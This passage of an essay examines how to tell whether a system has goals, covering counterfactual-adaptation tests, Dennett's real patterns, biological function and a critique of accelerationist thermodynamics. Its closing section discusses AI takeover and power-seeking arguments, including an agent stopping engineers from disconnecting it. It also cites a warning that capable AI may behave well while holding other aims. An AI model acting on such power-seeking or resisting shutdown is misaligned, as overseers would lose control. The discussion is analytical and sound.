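Two more experiments distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. If a dispenser gives out cheese regardless of where the mouse is, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice, so its position was only a means. If the floor throws the mouse left or right regardless of its choice, it no longer has a reason to adapt to the location of the cheese either, which shows that it was adapting because of what its choice would bring about.

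Kenton and colleagues prove that experiments like these recover the correct diagram of agents and their goals, under several assumptions. They assume, for example, that agents respond optimally to every change and that experimenters can make each variable depend on its causes in any way. They also assume that only an agent's decisions adapt for the sake of their consequences. This last assumption builds the definition into the proof, so the theorem can't show that having a goal *consists* in counterfactual adaptation, but it does give anyone who accepts the definition a procedure for applying it.

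### Thermostats, missiles and gases

Suppose someone replaces a room's heater with an air conditioner. The thermostat still switches the machine on when the room is cold, so the room gets colder and the air conditioner keeps running. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt to the change, Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. But if its designers had known about the air conditioner, they would have wired the thermostat the other way round, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent.

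Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for good results. After training, developers often freeze the policy, which is the program's rule for choosing actions. If its actions then start to have different effects, the frozen policy carries on as before, whereas training in the new conditions would have produced a different policy. So the training process passes the test of whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects, but the policy it produces generally doesn't. A policy that had learned to detect such changes from its inputs could presumably pass without retraining.

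When an aircraft turns, the heat-seeking missile following it applies the same rule to a new measurement, so its turn isn't a change of policy. To test the missile, someone would have to change what its actions do, such as by reversing the fins so that a command to steer left steers it right. Each correction would then make the line of sight rotate faster, which would cause a larger correction. In the earlier example of a missile 6,000 metres from its target, in less than four seconds it would be turning the wrong way as hard as its frame allows.

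The missile by itself fails the test, but the missile together with its engineers passes, because they would have swapped the wires if they had known the fins were reversed. A different missile could move its fins slightly after launch, measure how it turned and correct its own wiring. That missile would pass the test when its fins were reversed, though perhaps not when anything else went wrong. The lifeguard who changes her route when she hears about a new current passes the test for a far wider range of changes.

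We can test whether a gas aims for an even split by imagining a rigged urn, in which a molecule drawn from the fuller half goes straight back while one drawn from the emptier half still crosses over. Someone who wanted an even split would stop drawing from the emptier half, but each molecule is still drawn with probability 1/100. With 80 molecules on the left, one draw in five moves a molecule to the left and none moves one to the right, so the split becomes increasingly uneven. Maxwell's demon could do the same to a real gas by opening and closing a door, and the molecules would go on colliding according to the same laws.

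Kenton and colleagues give a similar example of a mechanism that doesn't respond to anything else. Countries differ in how mountainous they are, but physical law makes air temperature depend on altitude in the same way in all of them.

| System | What someone changes | Does its policy change? | Does it change if its makers are included? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mouse on ice | The ice, or where the cheese is | Yes, after enough trials | Already passes |
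| Rock in a pipe | The width of the pipe | No | Only if someone chose the rock to block it |
| Thermostat | The heater cools the room | No | Yes |
| Frozen policy | The effects of its actions | Generally not | Yes, through training |
| Missile | The fins are reversed | No | Yes |
| Gas in a box | Where moving molecules end up | No | Has no makers |

The test is better than looking only at behaviour, because a goal can predict what the rock does even if the rock has no goal. It can also distinguish an aim from a side effect. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to stop recommendation systems from pushing people towards extreme views by having the system maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than the clicks it really gets. They point out that if developers build the model from past users' clicks, a change in how people's opinions respond to recommendations will change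 the model, and so the recommendations. The system would then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. If the predictions came from another source, it might not be, although an ordinary diagram would look the same in both cases.

### Missing cheese and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their main targets is MEG, which measures how much better a goal predicts a policy than random choice does. Their first example is a mouse in a grid from which the cheese has been removed. Every path is then equally good for getting cheese, so MEG gives a score of zero both to a mouse that is looking for cheese and to one that is wandering at random. They add that, since no behaviour could score higher in this grid, one could say that all behaviours are equally directed towards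 the cheese.

In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so random behaviour is again as good as the best. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores zero for a goal it can't affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether the proof applies here depends on how one models the mouse's choices. The choice of model probably makes no difference, because if both directions have the same utility, MEG's prediction is one half for each at any level of competence, and the mouse scores zero either way.

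These examples show that a score of zero isn't evidence that a mouse has no goal, as MacDermott and colleagues warn. But they don't show that there is no fact about what the mouse wants, because someone can put cheese in the grid and see what it does, just as they could fly an aircraft past a missile in an empty sky or give the mouse a way round the black hole.

Their question about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would cream cheese do, and does the mouse have to eat the cheese now? In general, for any goal that consists of several conditions, there is a competing candidate that adds one more.

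Experiments can answer some questions about a mouse's goal. If ten details, such as the colour and smell of cheese, might matter to the mouse, and each is either essential or irrelevant, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible goals. An experimenter can identify the right one in ten experiments by removing one detail at a time. But nobody can write a complete list of details, and the mouse may have no settled response to some of them. Its goal is probably better described as vague than as existing only in the observer's mind, just as a hill is real even though nobody can say exactly where it starts.

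Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid, where each can smell the cheese and see what the other does. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To model this, an observer has to represent what each mouse thinks the other is thinking, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical problem for measuring goals outside toy examples. But a question can have a definite answer even when nobody can calculate it. Each chess position, for example, has a best result for White, though chess is too large to calculate completely.

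### A probe that couldn't tell two tasks apart

If behaviour leaves the question open, an observer might examine the system's internals. Researchers often do this with a *probe*, a small program trained to read some fact from a network's internal state. Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether probes could find goals. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks. In each task, a network had to separate two clouds of points that a straight boundary could divide. They then trained probes to identify each network's task from its raw weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Neither a linear probe nor a more flexible one did better than chance.

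One argument holds that goals are "not directly encoded" in a network, because many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, the ten units in a hidden layer can be arranged in any of 3,628,800 orders without changing what the network computes, so a probe that reads raw weights has to disregard many differences that don't affect behaviour.

However, the weights determine what each network does. Running a network on new points from both tasks would presumably show which task it had learned, unless the same boundary happened to work for both. If it would, the information was in the weights and the probes failed to extract it. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the design of the probes might be responsible. The proposal they were criticising used activations, the signals inside a network as it runs, rather than raw weights. Sorting points into two groups also isn't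 much like pursuing a goal, so the experiment is weak evidence about agents.

A better argument against looking only inside a system for its goal is that what the system is directed towards depends partly on its surroundings. A mouse might learn to search for cheese while being aware only that it is searching for something yellow. If only cheese were yellow, nothing inside the mouse would distinguish the two goals. Similarly, a simple missile uses the same circuits to pursue an aircraft on most days and a flare on others. An observer who wants to name the goal therefore has to look at both the system and its surroundings.

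### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalise the point about observers' choices. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer has to make a separate choice before judging whether a system meets each condition, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

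- *The boundary.* The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- *The source of action.* A wrecking ball knocks over a wall, and it seems wrong to call falling over the wall's own action. But whether a causal model finds the source of an action in one place or another depends on which variables the modeller includes.
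- *The goal.* A broken thermostat that always gives the output "20 °C" fits the goal of setting the room to 20 °C. A rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A utility function that gives every outcome zero fits any behaviour at all. Ruling out such goals takes some further principle, such as preferring goals that are useful for prediction.
- *Adaptation.* A fixed policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts. It isn't if adapting means giving a new response to the same input.

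The formal definition of an agent in reinforcement learning doesn't reduce these choices much. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as anything that turns a history of actions and observations into probabilities for its next action, and an environment as anything that does the same for the next observation. Swapping the labels "action" and "observation" therefore turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. A room takes in heat and gives back a temperature, so after the swap, the room is the agent and the thermostat is its environment.

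Kenton and colleagues had already accepted that the result of their test depends on which variables the modeller includes. In one example, a designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. When the model includes all three variables, the test classifies the blueprint as a decision and correct readings as its goal. The test classifies the thermometer as the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, and as the goal if the modeller leaves out the readings.

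Something similar happens in a common design for AI systems, in which a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring and an "actor" takes the action that the critic rates highest. A detailed model of this system contains two agents, an actor whose goal is high ratings and a critic whose goal is accurate ones, while a coarser model contains a single agent whose goal is reward.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame "arbitrary", which is a stronger claim than their argument supports. A passenger who walks forwards at 1 m/s on a train travelling at 30 m/s moves at 1 m/s relative to the train and 31 m/s relative to the track. Both figures are objective, and anyone can calculate one from the other. Abel and colleagues have no such rule for converting between frames of agency, and they acknowledge that they haven't yet defined these frames mathematically or proved their main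 claim.

Their supporting claims are also only about some, many or nearly all cases. Some systems are agents in one reasonable frame and not in another, but it doesn't follow that this is true of all systems. The mouse on the ice adapts under a wide range of descriptions, and it is hard to find one under which a natural gas does. The disagreements between frames seem to be mostly about things in between, such as thermostats.

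### Fixed variables, fixed answers

The three modellers of the thermometer don't contradict each other, because each asks about a different set of variables. Anyone who used the same set and ran the same experiments would get the same result. Similarly, it is true both that the thermostat alone doesn't adapt and that the thermostat and its designers together do. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), which defines agents relative to chosen variables and time horizons, likewise argues that this relativity is not an arbitrary effect of the observer, because its comparisons hold those choices fixed.

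The choices have to include how long the system gets to respond and how it can find out about the change. A mouse that gets only one trial on the new ice will seem not to adapt, and so will one that gets a thousand trials but can't tell where it went wrong.

Some sets of variables are also better than others. Kenton and colleagues require that an experimenter can both measure and alter each variable, and that no value of one variable logically excludes a value of another. These requirements would probably rule out describing a rock as wanting to convince people it is a rock, unless someone can say what it would mean for the rock to act differently while staying a rock.

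### Patterns that people can bet on

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defends a position between treating beliefs and desires as objects in the head and treating them as convenient fictions. His simplest example is a picture made of ten rows of 90 dots, each alternating ten black dots with ten white. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, while "ten black, ten white, repeated", with a list of any exceptions, is much shorter. Dennett holds that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

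If nine of the dots are the wrong colour, specifying which nine takes about 70 bits. If a quarter are wrong, it takes about 725 bits, so the pattern still saves some bits over listing every dot. If half are wrong, the list of exceptions is as long as the full list of dots, and the pattern is gone. The number of bits the stripes save therefore depends on the dots, even though an observer chooses whether to look for stripes.

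Dennett then turns to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on, and any other cell turns off. Some groups of five cells, called gliders, reappear one square further along a diagonal every four steps. The rule covers only cells, which never move, but someone who thinks in terms of gliders can predict a lot without applying it.

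Such shapes can even form a computer that could play chess. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing pattern with a general-purpose computer inside would need about ten trillion cells. An observer who realised that the pattern was playing chess could predict its future by working out a good move, without calculating trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of steps. The observer already knows all the physics of the grid, so knowing the goal only saves calculation, and it saves the same amount for anyone who makes the prediction.

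Two people can also find different patterns in the same data. Suppose Jones uses a simple pattern that predicts the next dot correctly 75% of the time, and Brown uses a complicated one that is right 95% of the time. If each bet is £1 at even odds, Jones gains 50p per bet on average and Brown gains 90p. But if Jones can make two bets in the time it takes Brown to make one, he gains £1 in the time Brown gains 90p. Dennett concludes that both patterns are real. Astrology, by contrast, offers an elaborate system of patterns, but nobody has got rich by betting on them.

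In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones attribute different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella and disagree about whether she will order the steak or the lobster, yet they predict her behavior equally well over many years. Dennett thinks there might then be no further fact about which of them was right about what she believes and wants, and that the choice between their interpretations would be up to the observer. He therefore partly agrees with Rajcic and Søgaard. But observers can choose only among interpretations that predict well, and most possible interpretations of Ella predict badly.

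Compression alone also can't show that a pattern is a *goal*. "It ends up uniform and lukewarm" is a very short description of what happens to coffee, and by Dennett's standard it is a real pattern. The philosopher James McAllister raises the related difficulty that data contain many patterns, and researchers need some way to tell which correspond to something in the world.

Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter standard, under which a short program should be enough to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. This excludes interpreting a cup of coffee as playing chess, because that would take a long list matching each state of the molecules to a move, and the list would supply the whole game. It doesn't exclude the coffee's tendency to become lukewarm, which anyone can read off a thermometer. Counterfactual adaptation excludes that as a goal, so the two approaches seem to work best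 together. Dennett's standard shows that a pattern is there, and the experiments of Kenton and colleagues show whether the system produces it for the sake of a result.

### Which disagreements are left

Part of the dispute is about words. Some people say that a missile has a goal because it corrects its errors, and others say that it has none because it can't cope with reversed fins. The two groups agree about how the missile would fly in any experiment, but they mean different things by "goal". It would be clearer to say which kind of correction or adaptation a system can make.

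The word "objective" is also ambiguous. If it means "independent of any choice of variables", Kenton, Abel, Rajcic and their co-authors all agree that goal-directedness isn't objective. If it means that people who make the same choices will get the same answer, Rajcic and Søgaard give little reason to deny that goal-directedness is objective. They accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if people state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They would prefer to study goal-directed behaviour in simulations of many interacting agents, but someone would also have to choose what to simulate and what to record.

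A more substantial disagreement is over whether examining a system's internals could settle what its behaviour leaves open. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs and desires are real only if they correspond to definite structures in the brain. If he was right, a good enough examination of Ella's brain would show whether Brown or Jones had understood her. Dennett thought that many small processes could produce the regularities in people's behaviour without any such structures. This is partly a question for neuroscience and neural network research, and the answer may differ between systems.

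The answer matters most for systems that can behave well for more than one reason. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good aims as AI systems become more capable, because behaving well may also serve other aims. Two interpretations that fit all of a system's past behaviour could then predict very different behaviour later. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), mathematicians still need to work out definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough for people to measure them in AI systems.

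Researchers also disagree about whether a goal has to be the system's own. *A Matter of Time* (2026) contrasts a machine, whose goal is usually specified in advance by someone else, with a living organisation, whose most basic goal is to keep itself going. A program could pass every test of counterfactual adaptation, and so count as an agent for Kenton and colleagues, but lack this basic kind of goal because it does nothing to maintain itself. This difference affects what counts as a mistake. A bacterium that swims into poison is making a mistake because it endangers its own survival, but a missile that chases a flare has no standard of its own that would make this a mistake.

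## Whether goals pass from nature to organisms, people and machines

In Tegmark's chain, dissipation leads to replication, replication leads to feelings, and people with feelings build machines. Each stage can produce the next without passing on its goal, because products don't generally have the goals of whatever made them. Bread, for example, doesn't have the goal of earning money, even though a bakery makes it for that purpose. So the chain doesn't show that people and machines are ultimately working for entropy.

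Tegmark defines having a purpose as serving one's own goals or those of another entity. A loaf of bread has a purpose in this sense because it serves the baker's goal, but it has no goal itself. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), the philosopher Samir Okasha similarly points out that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. So even if replication did serve dissipation, living things wouldn't necessarily have dissipation as a goal.

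### From dissipation to feelings

Replication and dissipation also need not rise together. Suppose two strains of bacteria take up sugar equally fast, but one uses nearly all of it for growth while the other wastes half of it as heat and so divides half as often. If they start in equal numbers, then after the efficient strain has doubled ten times and the wasteful one five times, efficient cells outnumber wasteful ones by 32 to 1, although each wasteful cell dissipates more energy. The efficient strain may soon dissipate more in total because it has so many cells, but that is a by-product of its success, as in Lotka's account.

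The step from replication to feelings has a different problem, because evolution doesn't seem to have a goal to pass on. In natural selection, some organisms leave more descendants than others, and nothing looks ahead to what those descendants will become. Like Mayr, Okasha notes that people can deny that evolution is goal-directed and still accept that the organisms it produces are. For example, a swallow can be heading for somewhere warm even though nothing was aiming to produce swallows.

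An organism's goal can also differ from the benefit that explains its behaviour. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which experimenters can check with lamps. He thought the behaviour's *function* was to keep their oxygen supply steady, while Okasha thinks it is more likely to be avoiding predators. If the lamps produced the right level of light where fish were feeding, the plankton would presumably go there and the fish would eat them.

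Biologists sometimes blur this distinction on purpose. They may say a worker honeybee eats eggs laid by other workers because she wants the queen's offspring to grow up instead. Okasha defends this as a useful way to describe the behaviour's evolutionary function, but he adds that the bee doesn't really want anything and is only responding to her hormones.

Researchers have to test an animal to find out what it wants. In one experiment that Okasha describes, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and then experimenters condition it to dislike that food. If the rat stops pressing, that is evidence that the food was its goal, whereas if it continues, the pressing was just a habit. The result doesn't depend on what helped the rat's ancestors to reproduce.

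Tegmark concedes the same point about people. He writes that "the ultimate authority is now our feelings, not our genes", and that human behaviour strictly speaking has no single well-defined goal. Someone who enjoys a sugar-free drink, for example, wants the sweetness, although the taste for sweetness presumably evolved because sweet foods supply energy. This weakens his chain considerably. If billions of years of selection for replication haven't made replication every person's goal, then matter's tendency to dissipate energy, which is one step further back in the chain, hasn't made dissipation their goal either.

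Sometimes an organism's traits don't serve the organism. Some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry a variant of the X chromosome that disrupts the production of sperm carrying a Y. These males produce far fewer viable sperm, but the variant benefits. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip. A sheep is then more likely to eat the ant, which the fluke needs to complete its life cycle.

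Natural selection produced both traits, but their purpose is to benefit the chromosome or the fluke, not the fly or the ant. Okasha concludes that biologists can treat an organism as an agent with one overall goal only if its traits mostly work together, which he calls unity of purpose. He thinks they usually do, because organisms have evolved ways to suppress internal conflict.

Machines are different in that their makers do have goals. But if engineers wire a missile's fins backwards, it will fly away from the aircraft they want it to hit. Nor does the missile acquire the engineers' other goals, such as keeping their jobs. A designer passes a goal to a machine only by building one that pursues it. Tegmark recognises this when he treats making an AI learn, adopt and retain people's goals as three separate, difficult problems, none of which would exist if machines simply inherited their makers'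 goals.

### Design, selection and self-maintenance

If goals don't pass automatically from maker to product, they need another source, and a designer's intention is an obvious candidate. It explains the sense in which a missile that chases a flare has failed. But it implies that a bacterium has no goal, and it can't explain where goals first came from, because designers already have them.

A history of selection can also give a thing a function, without a designer. Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping is the function. Similarly, he held that an action is for the sake of a result if it tends to bring about that result and happens because it tends to do so. His account of function also covers designed things, such as a missile's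 fins, which are there because they steer it.

Wright's formula is probably too broad. The philosopher Mark Bedau gave the example of a stick that drifts against a rock in a stream and creates a backwash that holds it there. The stick fits the formula, since it is there because it creates the backwash, and the backwash results from its being there. But few people would say that creating a backwash is the stick's function.

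Ruth Millikan's 1984 account excludes the stick by requiring a history of copying. A trait's function is what earlier copies of it did that helped produce later copies. Bacteria swim towards food today because ancestors that did so left more descendants, so the function of the swimming is to reach food. A bacterium that swims into poison because the poison resembles food has made an error by this standard.

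The drawback of Millikan's account is that it makes function depend entirely on the past. Suppose lightning struck a swamp and happened to assemble an exact duplicate of a living bacterium. (Donald Davidson used a human version of this example in 1987.) The duplicate would swim towards food as well as any other bacterium, but on this account its swimming wouldn't yet have a function. A defender could compare the duplicate to a perfect copy of a banknote, which isn't money if it didn't come from the mint. But a banknote's origin matters because people have agreed that it does, and it is less obvious why a cell's origin should matter.

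Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, look for the standard in how an organism works now. A living thing survives by using energy to maintain the parts that let it get more energy. The liver and lungs depend on the heart to pump blood at a suitable rate, and the heart depends on them. If the heart pumps too slowly, it fails by a standard that comes from the needs of the rest of the body, not from what hearts did in the past. By this standard, the bacterium in the swamp has the same functions as any other.

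Barandiaran and Rama set a stricter standard for goal-directed behaviour. The system has to start an action in relation to a goal, compensate for disturbances or try another strategy, and finish in a way that makes sense, by recognising success, persisting or giving up. A bacterium clearly has functions on their account, but it may not meet this standard, since it keeps running and tumbling even where food is most plentiful.

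Barandiaran and Rama's main example is a mistake babies make. If a baby has repeatedly found a toy under one cover and then sees someone hide it under another, the baby often reaches for the original cover. They explain this as poor coordination between the baby's goals and its established patterns of movement. They also think that habits maintain themselves, as a river deepens the bed that channels it, and that a network of habits can set standards distinct from those of the body. This may help explain why people care about things that do little for their survival, such as chess or opera.

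Self-maintenance doesn't explain everything animals do, though. Most Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and soon die. This behaviour hardly seems to maintain the individual, but a history of selection explains it easily.

#### A hurricane and the universe

A hurricane's winds evaporate water from a warm sea. The vapour rises, condenses and releases heat, which makes the air rise faster and draws in more wind at the surface. The winds therefore help maintain the conditions that cause them, so a hurricane fits Wright's formula about as well as the stick does. It doesn't fit Millikan's, because hurricanes aren't copies of earlier hurricanes.

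A hurricane is a borderline case because it maintains itself. Barandiaran and Rama distinguish simple structures that depend on a flow of energy, such as vortices and convection cells, from living things, which also produce their own components and a boundary such as a membrane. They acknowledge that other researchers dispute this distinction. A hurricane also does nothing to stay over warm water. The surrounding winds carry it, and if they carry it over land, it weakens and dissipates.

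The universe fits all of these accounts less well. It has no designer, unless there is a god. Selection needs a population, and there may be only one universe. The physicist Lee Smolin has suggested that universes reproduce through black holes, but selection would then favour making black holes, not entropy. The universe also can't maintain itself by drawing energy from its surroundings, because it has no surroundings, and it will lose its organisation if it ends in heat death.

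| System | Goal or function by design | By history of selection | By self-maintenance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missile | Hitting the aircraft | None of its own, unless engineers' choices count as selection | None |
| Bacterium | None | Reaching food, which helped its ancestors to reproduce | Staying alive |
| Hurricane | None | None on Millikan's account | Borderline |
| Universe | None without a creator | None, or making black holes if Smolin is right | None |

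Tegmark could instead rely on his own test for goals, which bacteria, people, missiles and matter itself could all pass. But each would pass it separately, and dissipation would have no authority over later goals just because it came first.

### From a tendency to a duty

Some writers have nevertheless looked to dissipation for guidance about how to live. Eric Schneider held that life exists to use up the gradient that sunlight creates. He and the writer Dorion Sagan developed the idea in *Into the Cool* (2005), applying it to convection, evolution and the economy. They claimed that reducing gradients is a purpose of life.

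The extension to the economy is loose. A trader who buys grain where it is cheap and sells it where it is expensive narrows a price gap, but a price gap isn't a difference in temperature or pressure, and no law of thermodynamics requires it to close. The larger problem is that "purpose" can mean either what something tends to bring about or what someone has reason to live for, and Schneider and Sagan's evidence concerns only the first. A person at rest gives off about 100 watts of heat whether they spend their days on charity or fraud, so the tendency to dissipate energy can't help them choose between the two.

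Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, draws a political conclusion from similar physics. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces the movement's public launch to a May 2022 tweet by "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. By December 2023, hundreds of people had attended its first big party. Roose's *The Automation Race* describes a loosely organised group that wanted AI to advance as fast as possible, without guardrails. It began as a cheeky response to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that had come to worry about the dangers of AI.

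The physics comes from Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Matter adapts so as to capture more free energy, which is energy that can do work, and convert it into entropy. They base this on England's work and write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which this happens.
2. Evolution is a special case of this process, and intelligence is a version of it that works on a shorter timescale. Capitalism is also a form of intelligence, because it directs resources towards whatever helps civilisation to grow.
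3. More advanced intelligence, including AI, will let civilisation capture more energy.
4. Regulation and central control reduce variety and so slow the process down.
5. People should help the process along.

They conclude that people should speed up AI development and let markets find uses for it. Jezos and bayeslord phrase the fifth premise as following the "will of the universe".

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an online essay, tests the first premise. It finds no error in England's derivation but points out that the derivation applies to systems driven by an outside source of energy. The universe as a whole has no known outside source. The essay also compares the Earth with Mercury, which has 0.38 times the Earth's radius but receives on average nearly seven times as much sunlight per square metre. The two planets therefore receive, and turn into heat, about the same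 total amount of sunlight (0.38² × 7 ≈ 1), but only the Earth has life. To predict that difference, physicists would have to study each planet's chemistry in detail.

Jezos and bayeslord support the fourth premise with Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Suppose half of a population leaves one descendant each and the other half leaves three. The average is two and the variance is one. In the next generation, three-quarters of the population belongs to the more fertile type, so the average rises to 2.5. If everyone had left two descendants, the average wouldn't have changed. The theorem gives good reason to think that variety helps a population adapt, provided that offspring inherit the relevant traits. But fitness here just means the number of descendants, so cancer cells that divide faster than their neighbours count as fitter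 even if they eventually kill the patient.

#### Hume's objection

The first four premises are claims about what happens, while the conclusion is about what people should do. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality slip from "is" to "ought" without explaining how one follows from the other. In this argument, only the fifth premise connects the two, and no discovery in physics could establish it. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* gives the example of infant death, which people tried to prevent even though it was common throughout history.

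A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* made a similar point with the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that the nutrients in her body return to the soil. The doctor may be right about how nutrients cycle through nature, but that is no reason to let her die.

According to *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a committed accelerationist might answer that entropy was always the universe's true goal, and that humanity rebelled against it by coming to want love, friendship and its own survival. Tegmark also concedes that people's feelings have replaced the goal behind them, but he draws the opposite moral. Even if the universe had a goal, people wouldn't be at fault for having different ones, just as a woman whose parents raised her to run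 the family firm isn't at fault for becoming a musician.

#### A law that needs no help

Urging people to obey a law of physics is also odd. As *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* remarks, someone thrown out of an aeroplane cannot choose whether to obey gravity. Likewise, the second law of thermodynamics would still hold if every government banned AI.

*The Accelerationists*, a podcast episode by Mills, Warner and Parsons, describes accelerationists as believing that faster AI development is "not only inevitable but morally necessary". These two beliefs are hard to reconcile. If faster development is inevitable, nobody needs to argue for it. If people can slow it down, the laws of physics allow both options and can't be used to decide between them. The second law of thermodynamics is especially unhelpful because it doesn't set how fast entropy must rise, and accelerationists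 and their opponents disagree about speed.

### The accelerationists' best reply

Accelerationists can answer both objections if they appeal to something most people already want rather than to the will of the universe. Verdon did this in a 2026 interview with the physicist Stephen Hsu, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, when he said that he is trying to maximise how long civilisation lasts. He argued that the environment keeps changing, so anything that stays the same gradually becomes less fit and dies out. To survive, a civilisation has to predict an increasingly complex world, and cheap AI can help it do that.

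Hume's objection doesn't apply to this version, because "if you want civilisation to last, you should develop AI" is advice about how to get something, like "if you want to catch the train, you should leave now". It also doesn't require anyone to help an unbreakable law, because natural selection is only a tendency, and a society can ignore it and die out.

But the argument now depends on whether developing AI *faster* makes civilisation more likely to survive, and no longer on the second law. Suppose that the risk of a civilisation-ending disaster is 0.1% a year, that advanced AI would halve it, and that hurrying would bring this protection ten years sooner. The extra years of protection would reduce the total risk by about 0.5 percentage points (ten years at 0.05% a year). Hurrying would then be worthwhile only if it increased the risk of a disaster caused by AI itself by less than that.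 The real numbers can't be derived from thermodynamics. They could be very different from these, and people disagree about them.

The reply also depends on what is supposed to survive. Hsu asked Verdon what he would tell people who don't want something much better than humans to replace them. Verdon said he understood the wish but wanted a morality that doesn't depend on what a mind is made of. He expected some people to remain biological, others to merge with machines, and some machines to have no connection to humans at all. The founding text had already said that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life. Someone could agree with all of Verdon's physics and still reject this morality because she cares about her grandchildren.

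Jezos and bayeslord also wrote that nobody needs to worry about intelligent but unconscious "zombies", because they would be at a thermodynamic or evolutionary disadvantage. They gave no evidence for this. Tegmark accepts much of the same physics but takes the possibility of zombies seriously, and thinks a cosmos full of unconscious machines would be a meaningless waste of space. In his view, conscious beings give meaning to the universe, not the other way round.

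Verdon's preferred measure of progress is how much free energy a civilisation captures. He told Hsu that free energy is objective in physics and suffering isn't. But being easy to define in physics doesn't make something worth having. Two data centres that each draw 100 megawatts capture the same amount of energy, even if one is used to design vaccines and the other to multiply the same two numbers repeatedly. Verdon went on to say that since people can't stop progress, they can at least avoid causing unnecessary suffering along the way. That is sensible advice, but it treats suffering as a standard for judging progress, which he had just dismissed.

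In 2026, Verdon still ties progress to the second law and calls it inevitable. In October, Adevărul's *Acceleraționismul, noua religie a modernității*, a post on a Romanian newspaper's website, described him as presenting acceleration as a natural direction of the universe. However, much of his practical case is now about power and doesn't depend on any view of entropy. He told Hsu that the greatest danger is a large gap in AI capabilities between one company or country and the rest, and that open-source AI is a good, if imperfect, way to prevent it.

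Powerful people outside the movement also oppose regulation. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that the Trump administration and parts of Silicon Valley have bitterly criticized effective altruism, an older movement that is still growing. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, accused groups linked to effective altruism of belonging to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants tougher rules for AI. His complaint was about their influence on policy, and the article doesn't mention thermodynamics.

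## What follows for artificial agents

Machines don't inherit goals from nature or automatically share their builders' goals, so learning an AI system's goals requires studying the system itself. The Future of Life Institute argues in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* that people should care about those goals even if no machine is conscious, and uses the heat-seeking missile as one of its main examples.

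### From the missile to superintelligence

The argument has four steps.

1. A machine has a goal in the narrow sense if a goal is the most economical explanation of what it does. The missile has one in this sense.
2. What affects people is what a machine does, not whether it has experiences. A driverless car that runs someone over does the same damage whether or not it feels like anything to be that car.
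3. A superintelligent AI would, by definition, be very good at achieving its goals.
4. If those goals conflicted with people's, people would be in danger even if the AI bore them no ill will. People who build a hydroelectric dam don't hate the ants whose nest they flood.

The second step is hard to dispute, but it also holds for an empty lorry rolling downhill, which has no goal. A goal matters because it changes what the person in the way should do. Stepping aside is enough to avoid the lorry, but a vehicle that steers towards people will follow them.

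The missile supports the first step well but barely supports the third. Its goal lasts for one short flight, and it can pursue that goal only by moving its fins. People who want a dam, by contrast, may work on it for ten years, and if one valley is unsuitable, they look for another. They raise money and hire lawyers, although nobody listed those steps when the project began. Concerns about superintelligent AI involve goals like theirs, which last a long time and keep guiding behaviour in new situations. The missile doesn't show that any machine has such goals.

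The same gap appears in arguments about power. *Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-Risk* follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in separating the claim that power would help with most of the goals an AI might have from the claim that superintelligent agents would therefore seek power. The first claim is true even of the missile, which would hit its target more often if it had extra fuel and a guard for its battery. But the missile never looks for fuel and does nothing to stop an engineer from disconnecting the battery. To do either, it would have to work out what helps it hit the target, which its steering rule doesn't do.

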